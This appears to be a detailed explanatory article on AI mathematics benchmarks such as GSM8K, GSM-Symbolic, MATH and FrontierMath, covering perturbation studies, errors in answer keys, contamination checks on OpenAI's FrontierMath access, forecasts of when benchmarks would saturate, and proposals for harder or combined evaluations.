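With only 30 problems a year, a 10-point gap for a single model could easily be luck. The pattern across many models is better evidence, but they all answered the same problems, so a 2024 exam that suited language models would also have raised all their scores. That seems unlikely to explain QwQ's 40-point gap, which is at least three standard errors. Even 20 points of inflation would account for only a third of the rise from GPT-4o's 12% to o1's 74% on the 2024 exams.

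New exams can also contain problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found such matches for 8 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME and 1 on that year's HMMT. Most were easy problems that barely affected the results.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

GSM1k copies GSM8K's style, so it cannot show whether a model has merely learned that style. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also introduced harder versions with extra clauses that require more work, and a set called GSM-NoOp in which the added clause doesn't affect the answer.

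In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
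| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. Their often-quoted drop of "up to 65%" is in percentage points and comes from Phi-3-mini, which scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K test set and 18.0% on problems with irrelevant clauses added.

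The evidence from changing the names and numbers in problems is weak. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) checked whether each model's score changed by more than chance would explain, given only 100 original problems. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful because the table in *GSM-Symbolic* lists identical scores on the new versions for the base and instruction-tuned forms of Gemma 7B, and likewise for Llama 3 8B, which looks like a copying error. When Ivanova and colleagues pooled models from different families, they found only limited evidence of an overall decline.

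The new versions also use larger numbers. One original problem has 62 toys in total, while its template uses totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that, on this template, more realistic numbers would raise Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three calculations right from 82.1% to 86.6%. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall, but it comes from a single template.

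In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that anyone who understands a problem should solve every version of it, and that their critics are therefore wrong to treat each answer as a draw with fixed odds. They accept that the declines are not significant under the critics' assumptions. They also found that 98.9% of Gemma 2 9B's calculations were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Over a four-step problem, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but Gemma's score fell by 8, so arithmetic errors explain only part of the drop.

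Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 open models with a method that accounts for how hard each template is. Eight models showed a significant change, but for five of them the change was not significant under any of the four alternative prompts the team tried. The team also confirmed that the numbers are larger across the whole dataset. A few small models seem to struggle when the numbers change, but apparently for different reasons, such as weak arithmetic or confusing one quantity with another.

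However, Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse when the questions included irrelevant clauses. People disagree about what the drop means, since a reader might reasonably assume that a questioner who mentions a fact wants it used.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting clauses for 945 problems. On all 945, scores fell about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. For example, it kept "In February, Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off" in a problem about a later total, but rejected a clause giving last month's sale price because a solver might think the price still applied. On the 117 remaining problems, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, a drop indistinguishable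 from zero.

GPT-4o also passed this stricter test, so better models cannot explain the result. It suggests that ambiguous wording caused much of the original drop. GPT-5.5 kept only 12% of the clauses, which may have left only the easiest distractions, but the drops also vanished with the 36% that a second AI judge kept. Ambiguity does not explain every error in the original paper, however. One problem asked what Liam should pay "now" for school supplies and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and o1-preview used last year's prices.

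### Errors in GSM8K's answer key

Cobbe and colleagues estimated in 2021 that under 2% of GSM8K's problems were broken, which would be at most 26 of the 1,319 in the test set. That hardly mattered when the best system missed almost half of the test set. A model that scores 97% misses only 40 problems, so broken ones could account for most of its apparent mistakes.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on most of the older benchmarks it examined, more than half of the models' failures came from bad labels or ambiguous questions. But some failures were real model errors, which researchers had overlooked because they assumed that any failures left on a saturated benchmark were noise. The paper proposed "platinum" benchmarks, cleaned thoroughly enough that a perfect score is possible. GSM8K-Platinum (2025) is the cleaned version of GSM8K.

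Correcting the answer key can separate models that had equal scores. Suppose two models each miss 40 problems, for a score of 97.0%, and 26 problems in the test set have faulty recorded answers. Model A solves all 26 correctly but gets no credit, and it makes 14 real mistakes elsewhere. Model B gives the faulty answer on 13 of the 26, perhaps because those answers were in its training data, solves the other 13 correctly, and makes 27 mistakes on the rest of the test. Once reviewers fix the key, model A has 14 errors. Model B still has 40, because it gains credit for 13 of the relabelled problems and loses it for the other 13.

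### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath's problems are far harder to check than GSM8K's, and Epoch AI's estimates of the benchmark's error rate kept rising. Epoch AI first had experts re-review a random sample, and they found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. ValueTheMarkets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* gives the early estimates as 7% to 10%. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flagged errors, Epoch AI released the corrected benchmark, v2, on 12 June.

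| | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Human reviewers probably missed so many errors because checking a problem properly can take as long as solving it, which means days for the hardest ones. A reviewer who follows the author's solution can also repeat the author's mistake. A model that works out its own answer is less likely to do so, and by 2026 models were good enough that it was worth investigating when their answers disagreed with the key.

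The errors in v1 lowered the highest score a correct solver could get on Tiers 1 to 3, to about 57% if it lost every affected problem. When Epoch tried to estimate how much of FrontierMath was within models' reach, it found that the same share of problems had been solved at least once by any model. The match may be partly a coincidence, since some of the affected problems could have been solvable as they stood. Still, errors in the answer key probably explain some of the apparent limit on what models could solve.

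GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% on v1 (roughly 17 of 48 private problems) to 73% on v2 (roughly 30 of 41). The corrections alone do not quite explain the change. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 affected problems on v1 and then solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have reached only 29. The rest may be normal variation between runs or a difference in test conditions.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that rankings changed far less than scores. This makes sense if the faulty problems lowered every strong model's score by about the same amount. V1 would still have been a reasonable guide for choosing between two models, but it would have badly misled anyone using it to judge how much research-level mathematics AI could do.

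### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has access to most of it, which no other developer does. Balunovic and colleagues object that such arrangements make for an uneven contest, and that outsiders cannot check results on a private test. In its post on GPT-5.4, Epoch AI set out what OpenAI could see in v1:

- **Tiers 1–3:** all 290 private problems, with solutions to 237 of them
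- **Tier 4:** 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions

Epoch withholds the rest so that it can compare scores on the two parts. If OpenAI's models benefited from the shared solutions, they should score higher on the shared part.

| GPT-5.4 Pro | Shared part | Held-out part |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The difference on Tiers 1 to 3 is in the worrying direction, and the difference on Tier 4 is in the opposite direction. Epoch AI reports that neither is statistically significant. The gap on Tiers 1 to 3 is about 1.4 standard errors. The Tier 4 gap is borderline. The simple formula used earlier puts it just over the usual threshold for significance, while an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, puts it just under. Epoch AI had earlier noted the same Tier 4 pattern for GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems,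 five of them in the held-out set.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be significant. OpenAI also has the text of those 53 problems, but not Epoch's solutions, so only Tier 4 has problems that the company has never received. The held-out problems may also differ in difficulty from the rest.

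Two later results also suggest that OpenAI gained no large advantage from its access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 without that access. GPT-5.5's score doubled when Epoch corrected the mistakes in the solutions. A model that had memorised the shared solutions should have lost points, because it would have memorised their mistakes too. It is unclear, though, how many of the corrected Tier 4 problems were among the 28 that OpenAI had.

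## Could anyone have predicted how long these benchmarks would last?

Several people tried, and most of their forecasts were too low. They did better when forecasting only one year ahead, when they could list the improvements already under way. Errors in FrontierMath's answer key also made two later forecasts about that benchmark less accurate, because they hid how much models could already solve.

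### GSM8K and model size

When Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K in 2021, they estimated how large a model would have to be to score 80% with fine-tuning alone. Their answer was $10^{16}$ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 model had. They called this a naive extrapolation, and two scores are enough to roughly reproduce it. Going from 6 to 175 billion parameters raised the score from 20.6% to about 35%, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase in size. The remaining 45 points would take another 4.6 tenfold increases:

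$$1.75 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{4.6} \approx 7 \times 10^{15}.$$

Models passed 80% in 2022. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) cites a 2022 result by Huang and colleagues, who raised PaLM's score from 74% to 82% by training it on step-by-step solutions it had written itself. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, about one 18,500th of the estimate. The version of Chinchilla that held the record of 87.3% before GPT-4 had 70 billion, fewer than half as many as GPT-3.

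The extrapolation failed as a guide because it varied only the model's size, while researchers went on to improve the method. Chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting raised PaLM's score from 17.9% to 74.4% without changing its parameters. At 10 points per tenfold increase in model size, the same gain would require a model several hundred thousand times larger. Cobbe and colleagues had offered the estimate as a reason to look for better methods, such as their own verifier, so it would be unfair to count it as a failed prediction of when models would reach 80%.

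### The 2021 forecasts for MATH

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group created MATH, commissioned forecasts in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prize money by giving probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Their central forecast for MATH in 2022 was 12.7%. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual best score was 50.3%, which they had considered very unlikely. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025.

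The 50.3% came from Minerva, which Google published on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the paper had appeared one day later, the 12.7% forecast would have looked slightly optimistic. That is a good reason not to judge forecasters by a single date. Still, they had given almost no probability to a jump this large within the year.

Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may have made some of them look more confident than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit. In its forecast of the best MATH score for 2026, 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile. Eli Lifland, one of the Hypermind forecasters, said a better interface would probably not have fixed his own MATH forecast.

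Specialists might well have done worse than the forecasters. Steinhardt had thought the forecasts for 2025 were too bold, and at least one person had told the research group that MATH was pointless because models were so far from solving it. A commenter on the review suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks had changed after release. Scores on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. When few people have tried a benchmark, a low score is weak evidence of how hard it will be for the next method.

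Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also beat the forecast (68% against 57%), but progress was slower than the forecasters expected at recognising images altered to fool the model.

A year later the forecasts for MATH were much better. The best eligible score on 30 June 2023 was 69.6%, close to the middle of the distribution Steinhardt had published in July 2022 and within the range Hypermind's forecasters gave. Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement and estimated what each could add, for a total of about 14 points. The actual gain was about 18. The list did not include the effect of larger models also training on more data.

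Knowing about Minerva helped forecasters a great deal. In a separate tournament, experienced generalist forecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, but they raised their forecasts after Minerva came out.

### What was within reach on FrontierMath

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 was within reach of the models of the day. The estimate rests on pass@N. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, the share of $K$ problems that it should solve at least once in $N$ attempts is

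$$\text{pass@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right].$$

A problem that the model solves on 5% of attempts has an 81% chance of being among those solved after 32 attempts. One that it solves on 0.1% of attempts has a 3% chance. As N grows, pass@N approaches the share of problems that the model can solve at all, and Epoch treated this as a hint of what later models might solve reliably. (The method would not work on a multiple-choice test, where a model would eventually guess every answer.)

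| Attempts by GPT-5 | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

The gain shrank by about a point with each doubling, so Epoch expected the total to stop just short of 50%. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

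ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had, and all the models together had solved 165 of 290, or 57%. Epoch then allowed 7 percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for further runs of the other models, which gave the cap of 70%. Of the other 30%, it attributed at most 10 points to faulty problems and considered the remaining 20 out of the models' reach.

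Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected problems eight months later. The estimate concerned the models of October 2025, so this score does not refute it, but the audit undermines it. Epoch had placed 30% of Tiers 1 to 3 beyond the cap, and errors affected a larger share than that. The 57% of problems those models had solved included almost every sound one if they got no credit on faulty problems, but only 57% of the sound ones if the errors made no difference to their chances. The true share of sound problems solved is somewhere between these two figures, and running GPT-5 another 32 times on the corrected set would narrow the range.

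Epoch's post also cited a projection that the best score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. This was too high for the original problems, on which GPT-5.4 Pro had reached only 50% by March. Only 57% of those problems were sound, so a score of 70% would have required credit on many of the flawed ones. The projection was too low for the corrected problems, on which Fable 5 scored 87% in June.

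### The market on Tier 4

Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* is a market in which people bet play money on the best result by the end of 2026. On 9 May 2026, when the record was 38%, its odds were:

| Best score in 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 12% |
| 50–60% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% four months later. The market stays open until 31 December, and its rules allow an updated version of the test if it is comparably difficult. They exclude scores that count the best of several graded attempts, and systems that cost more than paying people to do the same work. Lifland will make the final decision, but Astra's result looks likely to put the answer in the range that traders had given a 4% chance.

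Unluckily for the traders, Epoch announced the errors in FrontierMath two days after those odds. A solver who lost credit for every affected problem in the original Tier 4 could have scored at most about 62%, near the bottom of the range that traders thought most likely.

GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose by about 38 points when Epoch corrected errors in the test, though chance variation between runs may explain some of the gain. Astra then scored 25 points above GPT-5.5's corrected score. Someone who had predicted AI progress perfectly but didn't know about the errors would still have forecast too low a score.

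### Did each benchmark last a shorter time than the one before?

People often claim that models saturate each new benchmark faster than the last. The table shows the number of months, measured from several starting points, until a model first scored 90% or more with one answer per problem.

| Benchmark | Start | First score of 90% or more | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Release, Oct 2021 | GPT-4, Mar 2023 | 17 |
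| MATH | Release, Mar 2021 | o1, Sep 2024 | 42 |
| MATH | GSM8K passes 90%, Mar 2023 | o1, Sep 2024 | 18 |
| FrontierMath | First release, Nov 2024 | GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, Sep 2026 | 22 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Release, Jul 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, Sep 2026 | 14 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Corrected version, Jun 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Sep 2026 | 3 |

In order of release, MATH lasted 42 months, GSM8K 17 and FrontierMath 14, if Tier 4 represents FrontierMath. Those lifetimes fit the claim, but they no longer do if FrontierMath is counted from its first release, which raises its lifetime to 22 months. In the order developers adopted the benchmarks, with MATH's time starting when GSM8K was saturated, the lifetimes are 17, 18 and either 14 or 22 months. The three-month figure doesn't really measure a lifetime, since most of the problems had already been in use for a year.

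How long a benchmark lasted also depends on the score chosen as its end point. MATH and FrontierMath both took about 16 months from release to reach 50%, whereas GSM8K was already at 55% on the day it came out. Tier 4 is also so small that one problem can change the date when a model reaches the threshold. Fable 5 scored 88% in June, and henry later listed it at 90.2%, so a repeat run may have reached the threshold before Astra did.

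Three benchmarks of such different difficulty cannot establish a trend in either direction. But they show that a benchmark far too hard for current models can still be saturated within two years.

### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues used their index, $e^{-R^2}$, to look for the properties that go with saturation across 60 benchmarks. With $s_1$ and $s_5$ as the scores of the first and fifth models,

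$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of problems and $\alpha$ is 0.5 by default, or 1 to count every problem in full.

Suppose the top five models on GSM8K scored between 97% and 95%. The default index uses the square root of the number of problems, which is about 36 for GSM8K's 1,319. This makes the uncertainty 4.6 points, $R$ about 0.44 and the index 0.83, or "high" saturation. Using all 1,319 problems makes the uncertainty only 0.76 points, $R$ about 2.6 and the index 0.001, or "very low". A two-point gap on GSM8K is statistically significant by the usual test, so the default index can indicate high saturation even when a benchmark still separates the first model from the fifth.

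Age and test size were most consistently associated with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. But the trend with age alone was not statistically significant, and a snapshot cannot show whether newer benchmarks saturate sooner after release. The association with test size results partly from how the index is calculated, because the same two scores give a lower value when the test has more problems. The finding is still useful to benchmark designers, since a longer test can detect smaller differences.

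Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference to how long a benchmark lasted. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but the result is plausible because secrecy keeps questions out of the training data without stopping models from getting better at mathematics. FrontierMath was mostly private, and models still saturated its hardest tier.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. The paper gave ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, as one example of a test that had not yet become saturated. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

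### Do short lifetimes matter?

Some safety researchers worry that tests no longer show the upper limit of what models can do. When a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, its developer can cite the failure as evidence that the model lacks that ability. A test that every leading model passes provides no such evidence, and a harder one may take so long to build that models can already pass it by the time it is ready.

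On Epoch AI's podcast, the benchmark developers Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski were less pessimistic. Burnham argued that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem", and that even one saturated on release shows what models can now do. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, lasted about two years, even though reasoning models arrived during that time. Adamczewski expected both the cost of benchmarks and the value of knowing what AI can do to keep rising. AI also speeds up building benchmarks, perhaps by a factor of two, though he was very unsure of that figure.

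Adamczewski's own project, MirrorCode, shows how easily a developer can underestimate how hard a benchmark needs to be. In MirrorCode, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. He meant the benchmark to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks before its release.

Burnham's argument works for showing what models can do, but the safety researchers need evidence of what they cannot do. For that, someone has to find tasks that models still fail. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the suggestion is to give up at least one feature of the old format, in which tasks were text-only, took an expert a few hours, had easily graded answers and were within human ability:

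- **Use images.** Epoch staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored about 40%.
- **Make the tasks longer.** A model could play a long series of strategy games, or build a large piece of software.
- **Accept answers that are hard to grade.** The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI proofs by the same criteria as the contestants'.
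- **Go beyond human ability.** Unsolved problems do this, and some are still easy to check.

All of these take more time or money than a set of word problems. FrontierMath Erdős, which uses the last approach, started at 3%, but people and AI systems had solved a quarter of its problems within two months. Astra's further attempts at those problems showed that failures also depend on the budget, so even an unsaturated benchmark shows only what a model can't do with a given amount of money and effort.

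Epoch's other reply is to combine many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, gave each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$, then fitted these numbers to the scores of about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks. The score follows an S-shaped curve, which in its standard form is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}.$$

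With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of capability raises its score to 73%. Going from three units above the difficulty to four raises the score only from 95% to 98%, or about one problem on a test the size of Tier 4. An easy benchmark is therefore useful for measuring weak models and a hard one for measuring strong models, and results from models tested on both put the two benchmarks on the same scale. This method requires no new tests, and it allows a long-run trend to continue after any one benchmark saturates.

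The public version is the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it still separated the leading models. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. But a single number doesn't show differences between fields, and on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164.

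The index also needs unsaturated benchmarks, because it could no longer distinguish the best models if they all scored near 100% on everything. Nor does a score of 166 show which tasks a model will fail. Those failures would be easier to infer if one general ability drove all the scores, but Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves open a more mundane explanation, that developers work on many fields separately and improve them all in each release. In that case, a high index would be little evidence of abilities that nobody had trained for or tested.
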